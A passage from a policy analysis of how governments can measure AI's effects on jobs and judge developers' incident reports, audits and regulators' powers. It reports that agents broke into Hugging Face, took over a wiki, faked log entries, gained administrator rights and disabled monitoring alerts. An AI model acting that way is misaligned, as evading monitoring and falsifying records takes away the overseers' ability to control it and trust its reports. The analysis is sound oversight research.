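The North lost 12 workers in 2025, while the other two regions each lost 5 without the tool, perhaps because interest rates rose everywhere. If the North would also have lost 5 without it, AI accounts for the other 7. In that case, a simple before-and-after count would overstate AI's effect by 5. In 2026 the South lost 9 and the West lost 2, which is again a difference of 7. Bad luck in the North, such as the closure of a large call centre, could explain the first gap but not the one in the South a year later.

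Northern employers may have bought the tool because they already planned to cut staff, in which case the estimate of 7 is too high. The estimate is too low if AI also reduced jobs in the South in 2025, either because southern employers stopped hiring when they learned the tool was coming or because northern call centres used it to win southern customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn of similar problems in studies that compare firms with and without AI.

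Real AI products rarely arrive one region at a time. Anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT in the week it came out. Most of the variation comes from employers, who buy AI products in different months and use them to different degrees, and to follow it a government would need data from several companies:

- from hosts, monthly requests by customer, or at least by industry and region, going back to before most customers adopted AI
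- from application providers, what each product does and when each employer got access to it
- from employers, the number of people they hire and lose each month, by age and occupation

A statistics office could match these records by employer without reading any conversations. Anthropic's state figures are too coarse for this, because a state total combines call centres with law firms. The Census survey can help detect anticipation, since it asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. Their answers have become fairly accurate. In late 2025, over 20% expected to be using it, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a TechInformed report on a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

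The best way to keep employers' reasons for adopting AI from skewing comparisons is to randomize when they get access. If a provider has a waiting list and admits customers in random order, early and late users should be alike on average. A government could do the same with its own offices. For example, it could give an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its benefit offices a year before the rest and measure the tool's effect on waiting times, errors and staffing.

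### Asking employers for the cause

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had, because of AI, laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had left unfilled for the same reason. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and at the Senate hearing in July 2026 lawmakers were still asking for better data. Workshift reports that the White House also wants to track how AI affects job tasks.

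The bill is right to include unfilled positions, because a count of layoffs would miss most of the change that the ADP study found. But it asks employers to judge whether AI was the cause, and they may be unable to. If a department has a bad quarter and also starts using AI, a manager who cancels a vacancy there may not know which was the reason. A translation agency that loses its customers to a rival that uses AI would probably attribute its layoffs to weak sales. Companies also have reasons to slant their answers, since blaming AI may impress investors but annoy politicians.

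Some evidence suggests that employers' explanations are a poor guide to what AI causes. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Companies are better placed to report facts, such as how many people of each age they hired for each occupation and when they began to use a particular AI product. A law that required companies to report those facts and left statisticians to work out which changes AI caused would be more useful than the bill as introduced, though companies would also have to provide more data.

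### What would settle the dispute

Showing convincingly that AI reduces hiring of young workers in a particular occupation would take data from several waves of adoption. In each wave, adopters' hiring of young workers would have to keep pace with that of similar employers before adoption and fall behind afterwards. The fall would also have to be larger where employers automate tasks than where they use AI to assist staff, and still appear among workers with the same education. Doubters would have the better case if hiring fell just as much at employers that had not adopted AI, did not expect to and did not compete with those that had. Most of the 19% shortfall would then need another explanation. Existing studies include parts of this test, and linked data could probably complete it for common jobs such as customer service.

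The same method is unlikely to establish how AI affects total employment or average pay. Lower prices, new companies and competition spread AI's effects to employers that never use it, leaving no unaffected economy for comparison. New jobs are also harder to count than lost ones. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that traditional statistics can struggle to capture jobs that emerge from new technologies. A government that recorded every cancelled vacancy but missed new occupations would overstate the harm to employment.

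Some effects of AI are easier to establish than its effect on employment. An auditor can test whether a CV-screening tool is biased by submitting the same CV under different names. This is an experiment, so it doesn't require comparing regions. Loss of skill is harder to establish, because a government that didn't test people before they began relying on AI has no baseline.

After an AI agent breaks into a company's server, investigators with good logs can see what the agent did and establish that it caused the breach without using statistics. They would need statistics to find out whether AI makes cyberattacks more common overall, which is hard because criminals don't report when they started using it. Usage data can't supply a rate for disasters that have never happened, so a government has to judge those risks from tests and from developers' own reports on their controls.

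## Can a government rely on what developers report?

Lies are probably rare in developers' reports on their own controls, because a company that lies to a regulator risks a fine and a scandal. More often, officials get the wrong impression from a report in which every sentence is accurate.

### How accurate reports mislead

Developers choose what to volunteer. After OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the company filed an incident report with the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A count of formal reports would therefore have missed RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. The law may not have required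 a report, because it doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

Developers also fail to look for incidents. Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught. Until then, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it knew of no such incident. A company has little reason to look harder, because every incident it detects takes staff time to investigate, may trigger a legal duty and makes its record look worse.

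Developers also interpret reporting terms in their own favor. In 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, and told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release "experimental". It published the first version of the report about three weeks after the model. Whether a model counts as released can also affect whether an incident must be reported. The EU's reporting duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model it never released.

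### Two developers with the same record

Poor monitoring can greatly distort the reported figures. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each have 100 incidents in a year. Alder monitors poorly and detects 20 of them, while Birch monitors well and detects 80. Both report everything they detect.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents detected and reported | 20 | 80 |
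| Share of planted test incidents caught | 20% | 80% |
| Estimated real incidents | 20 ÷ 0.20 = 100 | 80 ÷ 0.80 = 100 |

Birch looks four times worse than Alder on the raw count, although they differ only in that Birch is more careful. If Alder also decides that only half of the incidents it detected were "significant" enough to report, Birch looks eight times worse.

The last two rows of the table show how a government could correct the reported counts. If it knows what share of planted incidents each developer's monitors catch, it can divide the developer's reported count by that share. But this works only if the planted incidents are as hard to detect as real ones. If Alder's are easier and it catches 40% of them, its estimate falls to 50, and it appears to be twice as safe as Birch. A developer that designs its own tests can therefore make them easy, which both raises its catch rate and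 lowers the estimate of how many incidents it missed.

Trends are just as easy to misread. If Alder improves its monitoring the next year so that it detects 80% of incidents, and real incidents fall to 60, it will report 48 incidents, more than double its previous count, even though its agents have become safer.

### How complete the reports have been

In 2025 the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell back to 40 out of 100, close to its 2023 level of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers revised their questions and added developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. A government would need the information on use and effects to monitor AI's impact. The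 index measures how much companies disclose, so a high score doesn't show that the information is correct.

Another way to judge completeness is to compare what companies publish with what they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight commitments. On average, the companies earned a little over half of the available points. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. But an official who read the same documents couldn't tell that company from one that had done nothing.

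Companies have monitored their own products for much longer in medicine than in AI. Spelsberg and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2017) examined 558 studies that companies had registered with German authorities between 2008 and 2010, covering medicines and other products already on sale. The researchers couldn't trace any report of an adverse drug reaction to these studies, and could confirm publication in a scientific journal for fewer than 1% of them. Many studies were too small to detect rare side effects. The companies paid the doctors who took part, and many contracts made the results confidential and the sole property of the company.

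German law required companies to notify the authorities of these drug studies, and they did, but the requirement produced very little information about safety. The comparison with AI is loose, because a drug study depends on doctors, while an AI developer can read its own logs.

The EU requires developers of large models to publish a summary of their training data so that authors and artists can check whether a company used their work. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that Hugging Face published detailed templates, but several major companies seemed slow to comply and disclosures remained vague.

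### An investigation by agreement

A government could ask an outsider to check. METR made such a check after the Hugging Face break-in, under an agreement reached with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

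The outsiders also improved the evidence they were given to interpret. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised questions about how OpenAI had built the dataset and noted that it was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice. It eventually supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR says the extra visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to expand and revise the report. OpenAI seems to have made the first selection in good faith, but a report based on it would still have been worse.

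METR had also described, in a separate proposal that The Decoder summarizes, what access a thorough investigation needs. OpenAI provided some of it.

| Access that METR thinks investigators need | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts or working copies of the test environment | Most of the relevant transcripts, many with small parts missing |
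| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Retrain models without parts of the data to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

The scope of the investigation left out even more. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, but METR's team examined neither. The team also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. METR therefore learned a great deal about what the agents did but rather little about how well OpenAI could mitigate risk, which a government would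 also need to know.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to quote up to thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and they openly acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their claims, and there is no sign that they hid anything. But any auditor that depends on developers' invitations has a reason to soften its reports.

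GovAI wants governments to require independent investigations, so investigators would no longer need an invitation from developers. These investigations would still depend on who counts as independent. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord have no common standard to meet. The EU's AI Office has been working with experts on independence and qualification requirements for outside evaluators, according to a European Commission workshop notice.

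### Questions a company has to answer

The AI Office doesn't need an invitation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how its powers build on each other:

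- Under Article 91 it can demand information. A company that doesn't answer, or whose answer is incomplete or misleading, faces a fine.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel formally warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how companies must provide this access and how the Commission runs proceedings that may end in a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation. The Scientific Panel has 60 outside experts. The European Commission's list of them includes Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the break-in for METR.

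The Commission used the power to demand information for the first time in late August. It sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies and a separate set about safety to selected developers that it did not name, according to Nemko, a testing and certification company. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, a figure that overstates the safety inquiry. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safety requests asked about external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

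OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. The office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and in October it sent both companies formal requests. Three months after the Hugging Face break-in, the regulator still lacked basic information. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

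In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December or January. These could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission has not published the replies, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more when compelled than they had volunteered.

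The AI Office may also lack the authority it needs. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. Unlike Fischer and Presta, Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable, though future incidents may not be. If the narrow readings of the Act are right, the EU has the least power over models in internal use, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

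A government that demands documents needs officials who know what to ask for and have time to read the answers. The AI Office had about 140 staff before its powers took effect, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and the other signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Even a well-staffed office couldn't use documents to discover an incident that nobody at the company had noticed, because the company would have no documents about it.

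### Logs, tests and employees

Logs can reveal what staff missed, but only if developers keep them. GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve, and METR's experience suggests that it should also specify where they must keep it. Over 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries that agents had deliberately faked to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But by 19 July, agents had administrator rights on a cluster of machines running the software that hosted the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but could not rule it out. Logs are therefore much better evidence if developers copy them, as they are written, to a system that the agents can't reach.

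The transcripts also contain far too much text for people to read. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is about three-quarters of a word). If they averaged only one million tokens, reading all 1,300 at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 working years. METR's team relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading, and found that the agents made errors that people did not catch for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. That may have done no harm here, but it would be a serious weakness if models were protecting each other.

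Government testing checks a report more directly. If a developer says that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, testers can send their own requests and count how many are blocked. This takes skilled staff, access, and sometimes permission to switch off safeguards, which the British AI Security Institute had. The right model must also still be available. After OpenAI deactivated the main model from the Hugging Face incident, even its own researchers could no longer use it. This was sensible for security, but it meant that METR could not test why the model behaved as it did. A rule on preserving data could require developers to keep such a model in secure storage, where approved investigators could run it.

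Tests reveal little about a company's habits. They can't show whether staff read the alerts, whether managers overruled them, or what happened months ago, but employees know these things. OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed warnings before the hacks. A quarterly summary could omit a fact like that without containing a false statement.

Whistleblower protection makes it safer for employees to report problems to a regulator. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for confidential tips in November 2025. Receiving tips takes a government little effort, but they arrive unpredictably and can be mistaken or motivated by a grudge, so officials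 need other evidence to confirm them. Tips may also become rarer as AI agents do more of the work with little supervision, because fewer employees will see problems they could report.

### Finding out whether compulsion helps

Nobody has yet shown that compulsory reports on AI are more complete than voluntary ones. Stein and colleagues expect most companies to comply with a legal duty to report, which is likely, but the German drug studies suggest that companies can comply and still reveal little. Counting reports won't show whether a new law has made disclosure more complete, because companies might just write more about incidents they would have disclosed anyway.

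A better measure is the share of incidents discovered by outsiders that the developer had already reported. The wiki takeover, for example, was discovered independently by researchers. If outsiders discovered 20 incidents at each developer, Birch would probably have already reported about 16 of them and Alder about 4. A new reporting duty would be working if this share rose among the developers it covered and stayed flat among the rest. If the share rose equally for both groups, better monitoring would be the more likely explanation.

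The new laws in New York and Illinois won't provide much of a test of developers' reporting, because hardly any known incident meets their threshold. A duty to report near misses would provide a better test. Checking reports against incidents found by outsiders would work badly for incidents that never leave a developer's own systems, since outsiders rarely find those. To test reporting of such incidents, a regulator could run unannounced drills and check which ones appear in the developer's next report.

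The AI Office could make a rougher comparison now. It has the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered and their replies to formal requests, so it could list every incident that appears only in the replies. But the formal requests may have been more specific, so any extra information could come from better questions rather than the threat of a fine. To find out which, the office could ask the next company the same questions twice, first as a voluntary request and a month later as a legal demand, and require the date on which staff detected each incident. If an incident appears only in the second set of answers, and staff had detected it before the company wrote the first, the company knew about it and left it out.

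## Which body should hold the data, who may see it, and does it change decisions?

The EU's AI Office is a regulator, so it can back its questions with the threat of a fine. A statistics office can instead promise that nobody will use a company's answers against it. A company might tell the two bodies quite different things about the same escaped AI agent, so the choice of body affects both what a government learns and what it can do afterwards.

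### Which bodies could do it

| Body | Power to get information | What its staff know best | Independence and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | Compulsory surveys, where the law allows them | Combining data and keeping it confidential | High, because it has no role in punishing anyone |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None, so it relies on agreements | Testing models | Depends on developers' goodwill |
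| UK AI Security Institute | None, so it relies on agreements | Testing models, including unreleased ones | The same, though it publishes some unflattering results |
| EU AI Office | Legal demands, evaluations and fines | AI policy, with a smaller group on safety | Also has the job of promoting European AI |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires | Disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes | No obvious stake in the AI industry |
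| New York's new office | Will receive reports from 2027 | Supervision of banks and insurers, its parent department's field | Too new to judge |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | The president's backing, but no stated penalty | Can call on other agencies | Serves the president |

The US Census Bureau shows how much confidentiality a statistics office can promise. By law, it may use a company's answers only for statistics, and other agencies can't obtain them. A developer could tell such an office that its agents had escaped 40 times and have little to fear. But the office couldn't tell a regulator which developer it was. The arrangement therefore works for counting CV-screening requests, but it wouldn't help a regulator deal with a particular company whose monitoring has failed.

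The testing institutes have the people best able to judge a developer's claims. If they were given the power to fine, they might lose some of their access, since a company that lets testers switch off its safety filters may reconsider if the testers can punish it for what they find.

California's emergency office takes urgent calls at any hour, which suits a 24-hour deadline, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a developer to fix anything. New York put its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline developers will have. The White House task force can probably move faster than either office, but the next president can abolish it on the first day, a weakness it shares with President Biden's reporting scheme.

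No body in the table is strong in every column. A government could give the impact figures to statisticians, the tests to an institute and the legal demands to a regulator, but that would scatter the information again, this time among its own offices.

### A central office or the existing regulators

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a way to connect them in 2023. Regulators would keep watching AI in their own fields, and a central body would deal with the developers of general-purpose models. It would work roughly like this:

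1. Regulators tell the central body about problems with products in their sectors.
2. The central body looks for problems that recur across sectors and come from the same model.
3. It sends the developer one request for information.
4. It shares the answer with every regulator that needs it.

A central body could spot problems that individual regulators would miss. Suppose a model undervalues qualifications from certain countries. An equality regulator might see this in recruitment, a financial regulator in lending and a housing regulator in the selection of tenants. Each would have a handful of odd cases, and only someone who saw all three sets would suspect the model. A central body would also save work, because ten regulators dealing directly with six developers would need up to 60 relationships, while a central body would need only 16, one with each regulator and developer.

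There is a good case for leaving most of the work with the regulators, who know their sectors and already have legal powers to act on what they find. The Institute gives the example of Sweden's Equality Ombudsman, who investigated how a state-owned bank's algorithm calculated credit risk for people over 60. The investigation did not need a national database of AI, and the bank changed its rules afterwards.

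Regulators' own methods, however, take a lot of time and money. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under supervision, sometimes with exemptions from the rules. Designing one typically takes at least six months even in rich countries, and almost two thirds of the regulators in one set of interviews said they had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. Britain's major ombudsman schemes each cost between the low tens of millions of pounds and around £250 million a year. A small regulator can't do much of this for AI on top of its ordinary work.

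The British government had proposed central functions in March 2023, including one to scan for new developments and one to assess risks across sectors, but it expected to take more than a year to get a first version of them all running. The Institute wanted it to start sooner with small pilots. The Institute also left open how far sectors could standardize their data, and step 2 depends on the answer. If the three regulators in the example describe the same fault in different terms, the central body may not recognize it as the same one.

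### What California learned by subpoena

California's emergency office receives incident reports, but the state's attorney general seems to have learned more about OpenAI's escaped agents. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold, so OpenAI did not have to report it to the emergency office. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegations that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed 27 of them.

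If both numbers are right, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and the unpublished incidents may have been minor or still under examination. But a gap that large is hard to explain by minor cases alone, and an official who relied on OpenAI's announcements would not have known about the gap.

Other states also sought the information. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states. State prosecutors therefore now collect data on AI, although nobody designed their offices for it. They can compel answers, which CAISI can't. But they act after something has gone wrong, ask about one company,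 and want evidence that will win a case, so their files won't form a series that shows whether the industry is getting safer.

The suit also shows that a company's openness about safety problems can be used against it. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own publications. In early October the company had disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Safety researchers would want every developer to publish findings like these.

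Near misses may be the most dangerous thing for a company to write down, because its own record of earlier close calls is the best proof that it could have foreseen an accident. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Hoefer notes more generally that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs to establish.

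Keeping quiet would not necessarily have been safer for OpenAI. The complaint also accuses it of misleading the public about its safety practices, and Bonta says nobody knows the full extent of the problem because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. Publishing all of the incidents would have weakened the claim of deception but strengthened the claim of dangerous conduct. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published.

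The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Counting each of about 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation would bring the total to 53 × 2 × $2,500 = $265,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting every person who was misled could make it enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Those demands probably matter more to other developers deciding how much to put in writing.

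### Who may see the reports

A government can limit who sees a report or what they may do with it. Each of the four main arrangements sets one of these limits, and a government can combine arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it makes possible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Customers, journalists and researchers can compare companies and spot omissions | Attackers and plaintiffs read it too, so companies write less |
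| Aggregates only | The public can follow trends | Nobody outside can tell which company is doing badly |
| Confidential access | Officials and approved outsiders can study the details | The public has to trust them |
| Safe harbour | Companies can be frank about their mistakes | May protect a company that deserves punishment |

Aggregates conceal each company's data less well when there are few companies, as there are at the frontier of AI. If a government publishes a total of 60 incidents from two developers, the one that reported 10 can work out that its competitor reported 50. To prevent this, statistical offices withhold totals that come from very few companies, but that rule might leave nothing to publish about the most capable models.

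Stein and colleagues, citing research on medicines and weedkillers, warn that commercial interests can conflict with public safety when governments promise companies complete secrecy. Neither the regulator nor the company then has to justify the information they share to anyone else.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the emergency office must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027, and the state may share reports with other agencies and the federal government. Journalists therefore can't request a developer's report, but the state's own lawyers may still see it. This gives trade secrets some protection but does very little to protect developers who report candidly.

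US aviation goes further by having separate bodies collect reports and enforce the rules. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, whose analysts may phone them for details. The analysts remove names before the report enters the database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, may not use the reports against the pilot, and it waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and US law keeps the Board's own report out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings.

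The NTSB rule seems the better model for AI because it protects the analysis of what went wrong and leaves the facts available to victims. A safe harbour for developers, of the kind GovAI wants governments to pilot, could protect a company's written account of what caused an incident, if the company reported it promptly, and still let prosecutors subpoena the logs. Removing names, as NASA does, would help less, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had reported.

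The separation between bodies would carry over more easily. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting usually aims at either learning or accountability, and that an agency should choose its aim before designing the process. CAISI could collect reports for learning and be legally barred from passing them to prosecutors. The attorneys general could continue to hold companies accountable using evidence they collect themselves.

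Under such a bar, CAISI might know that a developer had ignored the same fault five times and be unable to tell anyone who could stop it. An exception for repeated or deliberate failures would deal with the worst cases, but each exception gives companies another reason to consult lawyers before contacting the government.

### A framework the public cannot read

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that a democratic government, rather than a company, has the legitimacy to decide which information is too hazardous to share. The US government has used that discretion to keep its own framework for early access to models secret. In November 2026, the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

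Parts of the framework probably should stay secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a description of how a model breaks into a power company's network would help attackers. There seems to be much less reason to hide which kinds of model the framework covers, how long officials have to respond, or what happens if a model does badly. If the public doesn't know what happens after a bad result, outsiders can't tell whether officials delayed a dangerous release or just filed the results.

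Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* criticised the working group described in early reports of the plans, which included only government and industry. The research institute warned that this risked "formalizing collaboration with the very companies being evaluated" and said it left out groups including independent researchers, labour representatives, consumer advocates, state regulators and the communities that AI affects. It also objected that the plans concentrated on laboratory testing of frontier models and did not mention tracking their effects once people use them.

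The objection is only partly persuasive for tests of hacking ability, because a trade union has little to add to a classified cyber evaluation and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. It is much stronger for data on jobs, bias and public services, because companies and officials may not think to ask about harms to other people. Outsiders could help correct this without seeing raw reports, by helping to choose the questions and checking the published totals. It would also be worth giving a few vetted researchers fuller access, since outside researchers found the wiki takeover that both OpenAI and the AI Office had missed.

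### What hospitals did with their reports

Even a well-designed body may collect reports that nobody acts on, the failure Whittlestone and Clark feared most. Researchers have studied this problem longest in hospitals, and their findings are discouraging.

*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies. England's national system received 612,414 reports in the six months to March 2012, or more than 3,300 a day. About 1% of the reports concerned severe harm or death. By one estimate, filling in forms for the British system took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time health service employees.

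Eight of the studies compared incident reports with other ways of finding errors, such as reading patients' records, and gave no strong evidence that reports worked better. In one English hospital, staff had reported none of the unplanned transfers to intensive care or unplanned returns to the operating theatre that appeared in the records. In an Australian intensive care unit, however, incident reports included near misses that the records left out.

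The other 35 studies looked at what the reports changed. Nearly all (33) contained evidence of corrections to procedures, such as new labels on syringes. Far fewer measured whether patients were safer. Twelve described staff training, for instance, but only one reported a direct effect. Stavropoulou and colleagues also found no convincing evidence that reporting had changed a hospital's culture or priorities, and no study that explicitly examined whether reporting revealed problems in managers' decisions about resources. For AI, the equivalent would be a developer that fixes the flaw that let an agent escape but never examines whether it was training models faster than it could supervise them.

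Some of the successes are also hard to interpret. A children's hospital had 9.8 medication errors a year before it required two people to check each prescription it dispensed, and 6 a year afterwards. If the hospital counted errors from its own reports, part of the fall could be due to staff reporting fewer of them. At a group of American hospitals, the mortality rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by 26% after the group introduced a reporting system, but the group was running other safety programmes at the same time.

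A second review, *Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues, 2023), looked more closely at how hospitals responded to reports. It covered 41 studies with 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals in 17 countries. Only 15 of the studies described any action to prevent a repeat. The other hospitals may have acted too, because many of the studies were about the reports themselves. In a Finnish study that the review cites, 2.7% of 16,019 reports (about 430) led to a written recommendation.

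The review sorted 118 actions by how much they relied on people remembering to do the right thing.

| Strength | Share of actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 27% | Improving how syringe pumps work |
| Intermediate | 42% | Medication cards for emergencies |
| Weak | 31% | One nurse checking another's pump settings |

Goekcimen and colleagues cite a study in which weak actions failed to prevent the same events from recurring over eight years. The two-person check at the children's hospital closely resembles the weak example in the table but may have worked, so the ranking is only a guide. None of the 41 studies systematically tracked whether the corrections lasted.

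Who files the reports also affects which hazards they cover. In the studies that recorded this, nurses filed 84% of the reports and doctors 5%, so hazards in doctors' work are probably under-represented. If AI developers rely on automated monitors for most of their reports, they may similarly miss hazards that the monitors are bad at detecting.

Newer work describes much the same problems. Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, say that under-reporting, a lack of feedback and insufficient learning persist despite the spread of electronic systems. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a commentary by researchers who had analysed more than 60,000 reports, says that "too much data are collected and too little are done with it." The researchers think this also discourages reporting, because staff rarely see any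 result. *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting* (2023) recommends using reports to detect rare, serious and new kinds of incident, which they do well, and combining them with other data for the rest.

### Drugs and aircraft

Drug safety has a better record of turning reports into decisions. Reports of suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration contributed to many new label warnings between 1969 and 2002, according to a study in the 2015 review. Over the same period, 75 drug products left the market for safety reasons and 11 more came under special restrictions on prescribing or distribution. In Australia, doctors prescribed the antibiotic flucloxacillin much less after reports linked it to liver damage.

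Unlike most of the hospital studies, these figures show that regulators and doctors made decisions. They don't measure how many lives the decisions saved or how long dangerous drugs stayed on sale beforehand. Drug monitoring can also fail completely, as suggested by the German studies of medicines already on the market, which produced almost no traceable safety reports.

The evidence that investigating transport accidents saves lives is weaker than its reputation suggests. Stein and colleagues say that investigations sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries, and the work they cite is about the US National Transportation Safety Board. But aircraft, engines and pilot training improved over the same decades, and may explain some of the decline, since richer countries could afford these as well as investigators. The effect may also be limited to rich countries because investigations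 help only where someone can pay to carry out the recommendations.

The NTSB's procedure is still worth copying. The Board can't force anyone to adopt its safety recommendations, but when it sends one to the US Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, say whether the department will adopt it, and give reasons for any refusal.

### Why some reports led to action

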